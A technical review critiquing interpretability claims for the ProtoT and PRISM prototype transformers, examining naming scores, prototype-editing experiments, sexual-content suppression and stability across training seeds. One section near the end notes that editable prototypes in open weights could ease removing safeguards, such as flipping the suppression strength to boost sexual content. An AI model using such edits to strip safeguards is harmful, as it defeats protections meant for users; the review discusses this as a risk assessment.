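| SAE features, lower-scoring selection | 5.52 | 2.32 |
| LLaMA attention heads | 5.02 | 1.82 |
| Random passages | 3.20 | – |

The prototypes clearly score higher than random passages, and the typical one has a theme between moderate and strong. The mean score of 6.52 suggests a more mixed result than Yordanov and colleagues reported in the first version, where they wrote that the "vast majority" of prototypes showed high disentanglement. Prototype 7 in layer 5 scored 4, less than one point above the average for random passages.

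The gap of 0.61 between the prototypes and the better SAE selection is probably not due to chance. GPT-5.1 scored 384 of each, so if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2, the gap is roughly four standard errors. Still, under the same assumption, and if scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prototype would outscore a randomly chosen SAE feature from that selection only about 59% of the time.

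GPT-5.1 scored every prototype but only 32 of the 4,096 SAE features for each layer. Yordanov and colleagues chose these 32 by how much their activation varied or by how often they were active, and they say this choice favours the SAE. That seems plausible for variance, because a feature that is strong on some text and absent elsewhere should be easier to name. Choosing by frequency could help or hurt the SAE, because the most frequently active features may respond to commas, which GPT-5.1 would accept as a clean theme, or to so many things that no name fits.

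The most active 0.8% of an SAE's features are probably its broadest. The choice of features also matters a great deal, since the two selections differ by 0.39, nearly two thirds of the gap between ProtoT and the better selection. A random sample of the SAE's active features would be a fairer comparison.

The attention heads are an even weaker baseline. The LLaMA model has four heads in each layer, or 48 in all, so each head has to do more varied work than one of 32 prototypes. In their other measurements, Yordanov and colleagues defined a head's activation as the length of its value vectors. If they did the same here, GPT-5.1 had no information about which tokens a head attends to, the most natural clue to its role.

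### What counted as a theme

In their prompt to GPT-5.1, Yordanov and colleagues define a theme broadly, as a topic, a style, a punctuation pattern or "any other shared property that appears across more than one example". They tell the model to look at the strongest tokens first and to stop there if a pattern is visible. Otherwise, it should look for a theme in the full passages. This second step makes a prototype more likely to get a name, and it probably produced the doubtful name for prototype 27.

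The prompt also contains worked examples, all successful. One lists the tokens "did know well do know quite", "do do isn t as as", "does ? does ? does ?" and "known as recognized as known" under a single theme, knowledge and questions. A stricter reader might see two patterns, forms of "do" and forms of "know". Another consists of punctuation marks, which Yordanov and colleagues describe as a highly disentangled theme.

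It is reasonable to count punctuation, because a channel that collects commas may well serve a real function, and its name would be accurate. But if punctuation counts, a high score means only that the strongest tokens have something in common, which is a weaker claim than saying that prototypes stand for nameable ideas such as "woman". Separate averages for topics, grammar and punctuation would show how many prototypes are of each kind.

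The random passages only partly correct for this leniency. They show how often GPT-5.1 finds a pattern in unrelated text, but the top ten passages for any vector are related, because they are selected for their large dot products with it. Even an untrained prototype filled with random numbers has a larger dot product with some tokens than with others. If the semicolon is one of those tokens, the prototype's top passages will be full of semicolons, and GPT-5.1 may give it a 9. A stricter baseline would apply the same ranking to the prototypes of an untrained ProtoT, or to random directions in the trained one. That would show how much of the 3.32-point margin comes from training rather than from the ranking itself.

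All the scores in the table come from a single judge, although Yordanov and colleagues say they also inspected prototypes themselves. Another limit is that all the models are small, so the SAE features and attention heads of a much larger LLaMA might be easier or harder to name.

### Beyond the ten strongest passages

The validation set has 18,015 documents, so ten passages are a tiny sample from the extreme end of a prototype's range. They show what activates the prototype most, but not what else activates it moderately. This matters more than usual in ProtoT because the write gate has to send every token to at least one prototype.

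A text of 1,000 tokens puts a total weight of 1,000 into a layer's 32 channels, an average of about 31 per channel. If 20 of those tokens are dates and all go entirely into one channel, they give it a weight of only 20, and the other 980 tokens still have to go somewhere. Thirty-two narrow names can't cover ordinary text, so each layer needs either some very broad roles, such as function words, or channels that take in many tokens their names don't describe.

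The choice of text can also mislead. In a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier transformer, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion". A neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept when they looked at the sentences that activated it most in one dataset, and for a different concept in another. Each set of sentences looked coherent because each dataset covered only a narrow range of English. All of ProtoT's scores come from FineWeb-Edu, so on dialogue or computer code, the prototype for date ranges might turn out to respond to version numbers or to the word "from".

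A stronger test of a name is whether it predicts new activations. One language model writes the name, and a second, given only the name and some new passages, predicts which passages will activate the unit. The new passages should include strong, moderate and zero activations. Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Paulo and colleagues (2024) both used tests of this kind, and Yordanov and colleagues cite their work as the inspiration for the ProtoT method. In the ProtoT version, however, GPT-5.1 writes each name from ten passages and then grades it on the same ten.

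A prediction test could show which proposed name fits prototype 14. If "date ranges" is right, the prototype should respond to "1914–1918" in a table but not to "in the kitchen". If "prepositions" is right, the reverse should hold. Yordanov and colleagues have already recorded the data needed for this test, the write weights for the whole validation set.

Yordanov and colleagues urge caution about the names, but argue that methods applied after training carry the same risk. This is a fair answer to anyone who would use an SAE instead, since researchers usually name SAE features from their strongest examples too. It does less to support the claim that the architecture makes its parts readable by design, because that claim requires accurate names, even if SAE names are equally doubtful.

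A separate way to check a prototype's name is to change the prototype and see what happens to the output. Yordanov and colleagues did this with a handful of prototypes, including one for words that refer to women and one for New Zealand.

### Are deeper prototypes more abstract?

Yordanov and colleagues report that lower layers tend to capture surface patterns and deeper layers more composite and abstract meanings. They support this with four measurements of how activations change with depth. For one input, let $a_1, \dots, a_P$ be the write weights of the $P$ prototypes in a layer, which sum to 1. Two of the measurements are then

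$$S = \frac{\max_p a_p}{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_p}, \qquad H = -\sum_p a_p \log a_p$$

$S$ is the strongest prototype's weight divided by the average weight, and $H$ is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are even. With 32 prototypes and even weights, $S$ is 1 and $H$ is 3.47. If one prototype gets half the weight and the other 31 share the rest equally, $S$ rises to 16 and $H$ falls to 2.41. The third measurement is the Gini coefficient of the weights. The fourth is the mutual information between the token and a prototype's activation, which is how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the activation.

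In ProtoT, $S$ and the Gini coefficient rise with depth, while entropy and mutual information fall. Deeper layers therefore send each token to fewer channels, and the routing depends less on which word it is. In LLaMA, $S$, the Gini coefficient and entropy show no clear trend, so the sharper routing seems to be a feature of ProtoT. However, a layer can route tokens selectively without the routing making sense to a person.

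The fall in mutual information is weaker evidence of abstraction, and Yordanov and colleagues agree that it doesn't establish abstraction by itself. Some fall is almost inevitable because of how layer 0 works. Its write gate compares the prototypes with the tokens' initial vectors, before the model has moved any information between positions. The same word therefore gets the same write weights in every text, and mutual information is as high as it can be for that layer. In higher layers, the vectors also contain context, so the word alone no longer determines the weights. The length of a value vector in LLaMA's bottom layer also depends only on the word, which would explain why Yordanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA.

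So anyone with the trained model could list the layer 0 write weights for all 16,000 tokens in the vocabulary. That list would completely describe what those 32 prototypes collect, without any example passages. Prototype 11 in layer 0, which Yordanov and colleagues describe as encoding narrative in a school setting, must respond to individual words that are common in such passages, because its write gate can't detect a narrative. The name therefore describes the passages better than the prototype.

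Other published examples don't follow the expected order closely either. A prototype for COVID-19 is in layer 1, while the one for date ranges, which may respond mainly to prepositions, is in layer 9. Reporting each layer's average disentanglement score and the kinds of theme found there would test the claim more directly than the four measurements do.

Half-life is also a poor guide to a prototype's role, because it correlates only weakly with repetition and explains only about 5% of the variation in rank. The quarters of prototypes with the shortest and longest half-lives differ by 0.825 standard deviations, which Yordanov and colleagues call a large effect, but that comparison leaves out the middle half of the prototypes.

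### PRISM's prototype cards

Ley and colleagues present PRISM's prototypes on cards, each with a name, a training passage that strongly activates the prototype, and the top tokens in the prototype's logit signature. The cards come from a 1.6-billion-parameter model with 16,384 prototypes, of which 32 are active for each token. The average prototype is therefore active on only about 0.2% of tokens, so PRISM's prototypes can have much narrower roles than ProtoT's, which all receive a little of every input.

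Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 named the prototypes, working mainly from the top of each signature and summaries of the nearest passages. After reading the results, Ley and colleagues drew up broad categories and had the same model sort the prototypes into them. They describe the names as "lightweight, human-readable summaries of surface behavior" and as a convenience for navigating the prototypes. They didn't grade the names the way Yordanov and colleagues did, so there is no average grade to compare with ProtoT's 6.52.

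The main gallery has ten cards, one from each of ten broad categories. Ley and colleagues say they prioritized examples where the signature and the training passages visibly agree, so the gallery shows what good prototypes look like but not how common they are among the 16,384.

Several of the names don't match their own cards very well, even in this selection:

| Prototype | Name | Retrieved passage ends with | Top tokens |
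|---|---|---|---|
| P8630 | psychological concepts | "build a sense of" | purpose, belonging, ownership, identity, achievement |
| P4260 | scientific nouns | "wavelengths of electromagnetic" | waves, fields, radiation, force, attraction |
| P2065 | place-name completion | "The Riverwalk in San" | Francisco, Diego, Antonio, Jose, Bernardino |
| P13218 | year numbers | "entered World War II in" | 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939, 1940 |
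| P3014 | water bodies | "entering streams, ponds, and" | streams, rivers, ponds, lakes, wetlands |

"Water bodies" is accurate, but the other four names are too broad. Someone who knew P4260 only as "scientific nouns" might expect it to support "enzyme" or "neutron", but its top tokens all go with "electromagnetic". P2065 seems to complete names that begin with "San", and P13218 seems to favour the years of the Second World War. The name for P8630 is misleading because "ownership" isn't ordinarily a psychological concept. Another of P8630's nearest passages also ends with "a sense of", so the prototype probably continues that phrase.

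The name given to a prototype can also change with the example it is used to explain. Ley and colleagues describe P12585 as one of two prototypes for electricity and heat when they explain a corrected answer about light bulbs, but they call it a heat prototype when they explain a corrected answer about animals that sweat. The top tokens they list for the pair begin with "electricity", "energy" and "electric", and "heat" comes last.

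These mismatches matter less in PRISM than they would in ProtoT, because a reader can ignore the name and look at the signature, which has no middle range that a few examples could miss. But a card shows only about five of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so a reader can't tell from it whether the next hundred continue the theme.

The training passages on the cards add less independent support than they seem to. The clustering losses make each prototype point in nearly the same direction as at least one real hidden vector, and vectors that point in exactly the same direction rank the tokens in the same order. If a prototype's nearest passage ends with "electromagnetic", its signature will favour the words that the model expects after "electromagnetic". A well-clustered prototype is therefore almost guaranteed to have one passage that agrees with its signature. Checking whether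 the fiftieth or five-hundredth nearest passage still agrees would be more informative, since the prototype contributes the same signature wherever it is active.

Some signatures have no good name. In the smaller TinyStories model, the main prototype for the sentence about a strong dragon favours a mix of words that no short name fits. Ley and colleagues could estimate how many of the larger model's prototypes lack a good name by drawing a few hundred at random, weighted by how much each contributes to predictions, and testing whether each one's name predicts both the tokens it favours and the passages that activate it.

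## Does editing a prototype change the matching behaviour?

If a prototype's name is right, disabling the prototype should weaken the behaviour that the name describes and little else. Most of the edits that Yordanov and colleagues made to ProtoT had small effects that didn't always go in the expected direction, though they describe the edits as "highly surgical". Disabling a prototype for New Zealand did have much of the effect expected from its name. Ley and colleagues edited groups of prototypes in PRISM, either to correct answers or to steer the model away from a topic. The edits to whole topics had large effects, but simpler methods that don't use prototypes might achieve the same.

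### Three ways to disable a ProtoT channel

The first edit replaces the prototype's 512 numbers with random ones at the scale used at the start of training. The channel still works, but different tokens enter it and read from it, so it collects something else.

The other two edits switch the channel off. Masking the write gate sets the channel's write weights to zero, so nothing enters it. Masking the read gate sets the channel's read weights to zero, so no token reads from it.

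According to equations 1 and 2, the two masks should have identical effects, because channel $k$ influences the output only through the product $r_{ik}\,m_{ik}$. One mask makes $m_{ik}$ zero (if the code treats an empty channel as zero), the other makes $r_{ik}$ zero, and neither changes the other 31 channels in that layer. Yordanov and colleagues also describe both masks as equivalent to removing the whole channel. Yet in their results, the two masks often change the same word's probability in opposite directions.

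The code must therefore do something this description leaves out. It may apply a mask before the softmax, which would shift the masked channel's weight to the other 31. Masking the write gate of a "female" prototype would then move words for women into other channels instead of removing them, and the result would be hard to interpret.

### The gender test

Yordanov and colleagues picked three prototypes in layer 9 by looking at the text that activated them most. Prototype 7 responds to words such as "women" and "girls", and prototype 18 responds to words such as "man" and "boy". Prototype 2 has no clear association with either gender and served as a control.

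The edits were tested on seven sentences. One was the web-text passage that most strongly activated the female prototype's write gate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other six on similar themes, each containing the phrase "women and girls". The probabilities of "women" and "girls" were measured in each sentence before and after an edit. Excluding cases where the original probability was below 1% left five cases for "women" and seven for "girls".

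In the paper's headline result, masking the write gate of the female prototype lowered the probability of "women" from 3.21% to 2.68%. This is a relative drop of 16.60%, or about half a percentage point. The table shows all five cases for "women", with relative changes in the last three columns.

| Context | Before | After write mask | Write mask | Read mask | Random prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
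| "inequalities of" (web text) | 3.21% | 2.68% | −16.60% | +7.57% | −17.80% |
| "empowering" | 4.24% | 4.30% | +1.43% | −3.06% | −3.00% |
| "protect the rights of" | 13.54% | 13.23% | −2.29% | +1.56% | +1.37% |
| "equal opportunities for" | 10.14% | 10.49% | +3.45% | −0.76% | −0.67% |
| "climate change … affects" | 11.87% | 11.67% | −1.65% | +1.86% | +1.81% |

The large fall occurs only in the web passage, which is not typical, though it was a reasonable place to look first because the prototype is most active there. With the write gate masked, the average change over the five cases is −3.13%, with a standard error of about 3.5, so the true average could easily be zero. The probability rose in two cases, and without the web passage the average change is +0.2%. In absolute terms, the average probability of "women" fell from 8.60% to 8.47%.

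The results for "girls" fit the name better. The write mask lowered the word's probability in five of seven cases, and by 2.4% on average across all seven. The largest relative effect was again in the web passage, where the probability fell from 2.80% to 2.50%. The largest absolute effect was in a sentence about mentorship networks, where it fell from 38.3% to 37.0%.

Yordanov and colleagues note that the effect was weaker where the word was already very likely, and suggest that such predictions depend less on any single prototype. That is plausible, since "girls" follows "women and" in all six generated sentences, and other parts of the model can complete such a common phrase. Part of the difference is only arithmetic, though. If an edit shifts a word's log-odds by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by approximately

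$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} \approx (1-p)\,\delta \tag{8}$$

The same shift in log-odds therefore produces a much smaller relative change when $p$ is high. The shift that lowered the probability of "girls" by 10.67% in the web passage would have lowered it by only about 2.6% in the sentence about rights, where it started at 78.6%. It actually fell by 0.41%. The edit looks 26 times weaker in the sentence about rights than in the web passage by relative change, but it was about 6 times weaker in log-odds.

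Masking the female prototype's read gate raised the probability of the female word in 10 of the 12 cases, including both words in the web passage. This result is harder to reconcile with the prototype's name. Masking the male prototype's read gate raised the probability in the same 10 cases, so the direction of this edit's effect doesn't distinguish the two prototypes. Replacing the female prototype with random numbers was also inconclusive. It changed the probabilities in the same direction as the write mask in the web passage, but moved "women" in the opposite direction in the other four cases.

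Masking the write gate of the male prototype raised the probability of "women" in the web passage by 16.95%, from 3.21% to 3.75%. Yordanov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model balances opposing concepts against each other. Some rise would happen without any special mechanism, because probabilities must sum to 1, so making "men" less likely makes other words more likely. The mask also didn't favour female words consistently. It raised the female word in 9 of 12 cases, but lowered "girls" by 1.57% in the same web passage.

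The control shows that the model uses something in the female prototype's channel when it predicts "women". Masking the control's write gate changed "women" by 2.30% in the web passage but by less than 0.5% in the other four cases, where masking the female prototype's write gate changed it by 1.4% to 3.5%. The evidence that the female channel consistently makes the word more likely is weak.

### New Zealand and mental health

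The best result comes from prototype 9 in layer 5, which responds to text about New Zealand. Yordanov and colleagues measured the probability of "Zealand" after "New" in four sentences about the country's history. Masking the write gate lowered that probability by 9.96% on average. The drop was 21.54% in a sentence about the explorer Abel Tasman, 12.52% in one about the Treaty of Waitangi, and an average of about 2.9% in the other two, which were about Quakers.

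| Word and sentence | Before | After | Relative change | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women", web passage | 3.21% | 2.68% | −16.60% | 1.2 |
| "Zealand", Abel Tasman | 35.7% | 28.0% | −21.54% | 1.4 |
| "Zealand", Treaty of Waitangi | 91.9% | 80.4% | −12.52% | 2.8 |

The Waitangi result is the strongest of the three, although the relative changes make it look the weakest. The probability of "Zealand" fell by 11.5 percentage points, taking the odds from about 11 to 1 down to about 4 to 1. The most useful clue in that sentence is probably "Waitangi", which comes eleven words before the model has to predict "Zealand". If the prototype collected that word and passed it on, the channel worked as designed.

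Even here the model gave "Zealand" a probability of 80%, so the prototype supports the prediction but isn't its only source. The test also measured only one word, so it is unclear how specific the effect is. A prototype for New Zealand should also affect "Auckland" and "Māori", but not "York" after "New" in a sentence about Manhattan.

Prototype 9 in layer 6, which responds to text about mental health and communication, gave the weakest result. Masking its write gate lowered the probability of "mental" by 0.73% on average and by 2.20% at most. The word's initial probability was between 1.3% and 5.0% in the four test sentences, so the largest fall was at most 0.11 percentage points. Yordanov and colleagues call these effects consistent, which is fair regarding their direction, but the effects are too small for anyone reading the model's output to notice.

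(They also edited COVID-19 prototypes in three separately trained models, which is a test of stability as much as of editing.)

### How surgical are the edits?

The claim that prototype edits affect only the targeted behaviour depends on perplexity measurements. Yordanov and colleagues report that the edits changed perplexity by less than 1% in most cases and rarely by more than 4%, and they conclude that the edits do negligible damage to the model's other behaviour.

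A small change in perplexity is impressive only if the edit's intended effect is large, because an edit that does nothing also has no side effects. For "women", the intended effect is at most half a percentage point. Perplexity is also insensitive to changes this small, because it averages over the whole sentence. In a sentence of 30 tokens, lowering one token's probability by 16.6% raises perplexity by only about 0.6%. The probabilities of several other words could have fallen just as much without raising perplexity by more than 4% in total.

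The mental health edit shows the problem most clearly. The model predicted the test sentences slightly better without the prototype. Their perplexity fell by 1.20% on average, which is more than the average change in the target word.

The New Zealand edit can more fairly be called surgical. Perplexity rose by 1.62% on average and by 3.47% at most. Some of this rise is the intended effect, because perplexity is measured over the whole sentence, including the word "Zealand". In a 20-token sentence, a 21.54% fall in that word's probability would raise perplexity by about 1.2%. The edit therefore seems to have changed the model's predictions for the rest of the sentence fairly little.

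However, all these figures come from sentences in which the researchers wanted the behaviour to change. Unintended effects matter most in unrelated text, such as a recipe or a page about tax law. An edit leaves the layer's other 31 channels, the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream intact, so removing almost any one channel might leave perplexity nearly unchanged. Masking the control prototype also had very little effect on perplexity, which is consistent with this.

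### What a convincing editing test requires

A stronger test would start with many prototypes, chosen at random or by a rule fixed in advance. Yordanov and colleagues chose prototypes whose top passages suggested a clear concept. This is a sensible way to find promising cases, but it can't show how common they are among the 384. In the stronger test, researchers would also use each prototype's name to predict which words will become less likely and which should stay the same, and write those predictions down before editing.

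The test would also need more than one control. The simplest option is to mask each of the 32 channels in a layer in turn and rank them by how much the target word's probability falls. If the names meant nothing, the named prototype would rank first in about one sentence in 32. The ranking would also address a weakness of the current control, which may have had little effect because the model barely used that channel in these sentences. A better control would be a channel that the model uses as much as the named prototype but whose name is unrelated to the target word.

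The test also needs new sentences, because the passage that activates a prototype most is likely to show an effect but gives a poor estimate of its usual size. A few hundred passages of ordinary web text would give a fairer average. They should include sentences where gender decides the next word, such as a choice between "he" and "she" after a sentence about someone's aunt. In the existing test, most sentences only require the model to continue a list about women and girls. Strengthening the channel should also have the opposite effect to masking it.

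The most important comparison is with a model that has no prototypes. Yordanov and colleagues could use the LLaMA and SAEs from their naming comparison to find an SAE feature for words about women, then weaken it until "women" falls by as many percentage points as it did in ProtoT. They could then compare the side effects on unrelated text, and do the same with an attention head. Without this comparison, the results show that people can edit ProtoT, but not that its architecture makes editing easier.

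### Correcting answers with PRISM

An edit to PRISM is more direct because, with the residual held fixed, it changes the logits themselves and no later layer can compensate. The tokens in the prototype's signature are therefore bound to become more or less likely. Experiments need to test whether such edits are useful and whether they do anything that a simpler change to the output would not.

Ley and colleagues first used prototypes to improve scores on multiple-choice tests. They froze the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM and trained a small linear "controller" for each test, which adjusts the model's score for every answer:

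$$s'(c) = s(c) + \beta \cdot \phi(c)$$

Here $s(c)$ is the model's own score for answer $c$, $\phi(c)$ lists the activations of selected prototypes or their contributions to the answer, and $\beta$ holds the trained weights. The researchers trained the controller on each test's training questions and measured its accuracy on separate questions. For comparison, they trained controllers the same way on SAE features from the same PRISM model.

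| Test | PRISM | With prototype controller | With SAE controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 41.86% | 43.24% | 43.37% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 35.20% | 37.20% | 34.20% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 30.38% | 31.50% | 29.44% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 54.88% | 61.27% | 56.58% |
| Mean | 40.58% | 43.30% | 40.90% |

On average, the prototype controllers raised accuracy by 2.72 percentage points and the SAE controllers raised it by 0.32. More than half of the prototype gain comes from ARC Easy. The two-point gain on OpenBookQA is ten more correct answers out of 500, and the SAE controllers did slightly better on HellaSwag. These averages exclude tests with only two possible answers, where neither kind of controller helped consistently.

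The SAE was at a serious disadvantage because it trained on 10 million tokens, while the prototypes trained together with the model on 10 billion. A better-trained SAE might close much of the gap. Another useful baseline would be a controller that works directly from the 1,600 numbers in the final hidden vector. If that controller gained as much, the prototypes would make the correction easier to inspect but wouldn't be the reason for the gain.

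The main attraction is being able to inspect the correction. For example, on a question about what the green parts of a living thing absorb, PRISM chose "carbon dioxide" and the controller changed the answer to "light". It strengthened a prototype whose top tokens include "wavelengths", "rays" and "light", which makes sense. It also weakened a prototype that Ley and colleagues describe as a distractor about carbon and agriculture, with top tokens such as "agriculture", "forestry" and "crops". The tokens they list don't include "carbon" or "dioxide", so it is less clear why weakening this prototype should count against "carbon dioxide". The controller may have learned only that this prototype tended to be active for wrong answers in the training questions.

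The controller learned its weights from labelled questions, and the researchers looked up the prototypes afterwards, so nobody chose these edits by name. The experiment therefore shows that prototype activations contain useful information about the answers, but it doesn't show that a person could predict the effect of editing a prototype from its name.

### Steering PRISM towards or away from a topic

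For topics, Ley and colleagues did choose the prototypes in advance. They add a correction to the logits at every step:

$$\Delta \ell_t = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \tilde a_{t,i}\,(W p_i) \tag{9}$$

$S$ is the chosen group of prototypes, $\tilde a_{t,i}$ measures how similar prototype $i$ is to the current hidden vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the topic and a negative one suppresses it.

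When a group of science and technology prototypes were boosted, the continuation of a text about phishing mentioned browser security tools and attackers "in the cloud". The original text was already about online banking and passwords, so this is at most weak evidence that boosting changed the topic. When the same group was suppressed, the continuation still mentioned cyber criminals and the National Cyber Security Alliance.

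Boosting a single prototype gives clearer examples. Ley and colleagues raised a prototype's activation until the top token in its signature got about as much support as the token the model already ranked highest. Boosting a cancer prototype produced a passage about a study of smoking, and boosting a courts prototype produced one about a new legal system. The added logits explain why the word "cancer" appeared. The rest of that passage stayed on topic because the model's ordinary layers used the words already written as context.

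The largest test concerned sexual content. Ley and colleagues compared the top tokens of every prototype's signature with a list of sexual keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, or about 0.5%. They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without those prototypes suppressed, from prompts designed to elicit sexual content. Another language model, Mistral Small, scored each text for sexual content and quality, both from 0 to 2. Suppression cut the mean sexual-content score from 0.668 to 0.154, while mean quality stayed at about 1.0.

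The effect is large, and the number of texts rules out chance, but about 96% of the fall in the mean came from texts that were not explicit. A score of 1 means restrained discussion of sexuality, such as clinical, survey or policy writing, and only a score of 2 means substantial or explicit content. Without suppression, 32,275 texts scored 1 and 555 scored 2. Someone who wanted a model to avoid pornography but still answer questions about sexual health might count much of this reduction as damage.

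Among the 555 explicit texts, the mean score fell from 2 to 0.144. Part of this fall would probably have happened without the edit, because these texts are the extreme cases from one round of random sampling. A second unedited round from the same prompts would probably have produced fewer explicit texts. Chance also raises some scores, since 2,060 texts that had scored 0 scored higher with suppression. A second set of unedited texts would show how much of each change was due to the edit.

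The quality score stayed stable, but it could miss some decline in the text. A score of 1 means that a text is understandable but awkward or repetitive, and a three-point scale leaves little room below that to record further decline. In one published pair, the edited text shifts from explicit images to cameras and includes the phrase "this is called the portrait mode", yet it and the original both scored 1 for quality. Quality did fall sharply at four times the suppression strength.

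### Would a list of banned words do as well?

Ley and colleagues' edit is in effect a penalty on sexual vocabulary that varies with the context, although they stress that they suppress prototypes and not individual words. They found the prototypes by looking for certain words in their signatures, and the edit lowers the logits of the tokens in those signatures.

The penalty is also strong. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 would cancel an active prototype's contribution, but the experiment used −5, which reverses the contribution and makes it four times as large. The cancer prototype's signature adds 4.43 to the logit of "cancer" at full activation. At a similarity of 0.3, a setting of −5 would lower that logit by 6.6 and divide the word's odds, relative to an unaffected word, by about 770. Suppression also uses the similarities of all the prototypes in the group, including those outside the 32 active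 ones, so it can penalise words based on prototypes that did not contribute to the original prediction.

The obvious baseline is to subtract a fixed amount from the logits of the same keywords at every step. This would work on any language model and would probably lower the judge's score substantially, since it is hard to write explicit text without those words. But it would penalise "sex" equally in a pornographic story and in a census table, and it would miss words that aren't on the list. PRISM's method should handle both cases better, because its penalty grows when the context resembles the flagged prototypes and also applies to related words in those prototypes' signatures.

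A closer comparison would keep equation 9 but replace each prototype with the output matrix's row for a keyword. The penalty would still depend on context. If this method matched PRISM at the same text quality, prototypes would be a convenient way to find the right directions but would give no special control over the model.

Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword search also flagged some prototypes that are not specifically about sex. One of them, labelled "Explorations of gender and sexuality", supports "woman", "girl", "female" and "transgender". Suppressing it could distort ordinary writing about women or transgender people, but the test didn't measure this because every prompt was meant to elicit sexual content. Running the edited model on biographies, medical advice and news would be an easy way to check.

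### Editable concepts in open weights

If prototypes do make concepts easy to edit, they make it easy for anyone who has the model, whether the aim is to remove a bias or a safeguard. Yordanov and colleagues warn in their impact statement that releasing the weights of a strong ProtoT could make it easier for "bad (and good) actors" to change its behaviour.

The ProtoT edits so far are too weak to be a practical concern, since a change of half a percentage point wouldn't disable a safeguard. PRISM is closer to a practical concern, because changing the sign of $\alpha$ would turn the suppression of sexual content into a boost. People with access to a model's weights can already retrain it to remove safeguards, so prototypes wouldn't create the risk. But they could make such changes easier, since an edit at the output needs no training data and very little computation.

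## Are the roles stable across training runs and rewordings?

If a role is stable, retraining should produce a prototype for the same concept, and disabling that prototype should change the same predictions in the same direction. The prototype should also respond as it did before when the text is harmlessly reworded. Yordanov and colleagues found one concept again when they retrained ProtoT, but the matching prototypes affected predictions differently. Their rewording tests mostly measure the model's output, so they provide little evidence about individual prototypes.

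### A COVID prototype in three models

Yordanov and colleagues tested whether one concept, COVID-19, would reappear after retraining. They trained two more models with different seeds (the numbers that determine the random start) and looked through the passages that activated each prototype most. All three models had a prototype that responded most strongly to terms related to the pandemic. It was prototype 14 in layer 1 of the original model, prototype 29 in layer 7 of the second and prototype 31 in layer 6 of the third.

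The numbering of prototypes within a layer is arbitrary, but the difference in depth could matter. In layer 1, the write gate compares the prototype with vectors that contain context from only one earlier mixer, while in layers 6 and 7 the vectors contain context from six or seven mixers. The layer 1 prototype may therefore respond mainly to the word "COVID", and the other two to the topic.

To test whether the three prototypes do the same job, the researchers repeated the gender test's edits on each one and measured the probability of "COVID" in sentences about the pandemic, again excluding cases where that probability started below 1%. The table shows the relative changes with the write gate masked.

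| Model | Prototype | Cases | Fell | Rose | Mean change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Layer 1, no. 14 | 11 | 5 | 6 | +0.16% | −1.72% to +2.26% |
| Second | Layer 7, no. 29 | 14 | 6 | 7 | −0.63% | −8.36% to +2.02% |
| Third | Layer 6, no. 31 | 16 | 9 | 7 | −0.13% | −21.97% to +27.32% |

If these prototypes helped the model predict "COVID", masking them should make the word less likely. Its probability fell in 20 of the 41 cases, rose in 20 and stayed the same in one.

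In the original model, the effects are close to zero. The third model has large relative effects in both directions. The probability of "COVID" fell by 21.97% in a sentence about rehabilitation for lung damage and rose by 27.32% in one about hospitals running out of ventilators. The word started at between 2% and 3% in both sentences, so each change is only about 0.6 percentage points. The rise is better supported, because all three ways of disabling the prototype raised the probability in the ventilator sentence, by 22 to 27%. In the rehabilitation sentence, only the write mask lowered it, and the other two edits raised it by about 4%.

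Only one test sentence mentions COVID before the model has to predict the word again, which makes it the fairest test of a channel that is supposed to carry words forward. In the second model, the write mask lowered the probability of "COVID" in that sentence from 48.7% to 44.6%, the largest change in percentage points of any write mask. But the same edit raised the probability by 0.52% in the original model and by 6.31% in the third. Masking the second model's read gate changed it by only 0.08%, which suggests that later tokens use little information from this channel. The drop may instead come from the write mask sending words about COVID into other channels.

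The paper's summary table gives a mean change of −4.52% for COVID, which looks similar to the results for the other concepts. According to the caption, when the researchers tested a concept in several models, they used the most negative change for each sentence. The mean of all 41 changes is −0.22%, and using the most positive change for each sentence would have given +2.46%.

### What one concept can show

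Yordanov and colleagues conclude that the concept reliably gets its own prototype, which they describe as a robust property of the architecture, but that the mechanisms "can differ significantly between model initializations". They argue that the effects are uneven because gender is a contrast between two opposites, which allows relative comparisons, while COVID has no opposite.

New Zealand has no opposite either, yet masking its prototype lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences. The lack of an opposite also doesn't explain why the same edit would raise the probability in one sentence and lower it in another. A simpler possibility is that the third model's channel covers disease in general. If it supports "influenza" and "pneumonia" more than "COVID" in the ventilator sentence, disabling it would make "COVID" more likely by weakening the alternatives. Yordanov and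 colleagues describe the three prototypes as encoding "pandemic- or disease-related knowledge". Measuring the total probability of all disease words would show whether this broader description fits.

The experiment shows that a concept can get a prototype again after retraining, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. If only half of the original model's concepts recurred in any new model, a concept chosen at random would still appear in both new models a quarter of the time. COVID wasn't chosen at random, and it is more likely than most concepts to recur because it has a distinctive vocabulary and is common in recent web text.

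A proper estimate would require looking for a match for each of the 384 prototypes. Researchers could run two separately trained models on the same text and, for each prototype in the first, find the one in the second whose write weights rise and fall most similarly. Write weights can be compared across models, but prototype vectors can't be compared directly, because each training run develops its own hidden space and the same direction can mean different things in two models. Some matches would look good by chance, since each is the best of 384, so researchers would also have to run the same procedure on untrained models for comparison. An easier first step would be to compare the names GPT-5.1 has already given to the prototypes of ProtoT models with different seeds.

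### Sparse autoencoders also change with the seed

Even if few of ProtoT's roles recur across training runs, it wouldn't necessarily be less stable than its main rival, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors, which detect the features, and once using the decoder vectors, which rebuild the model's activations from them. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

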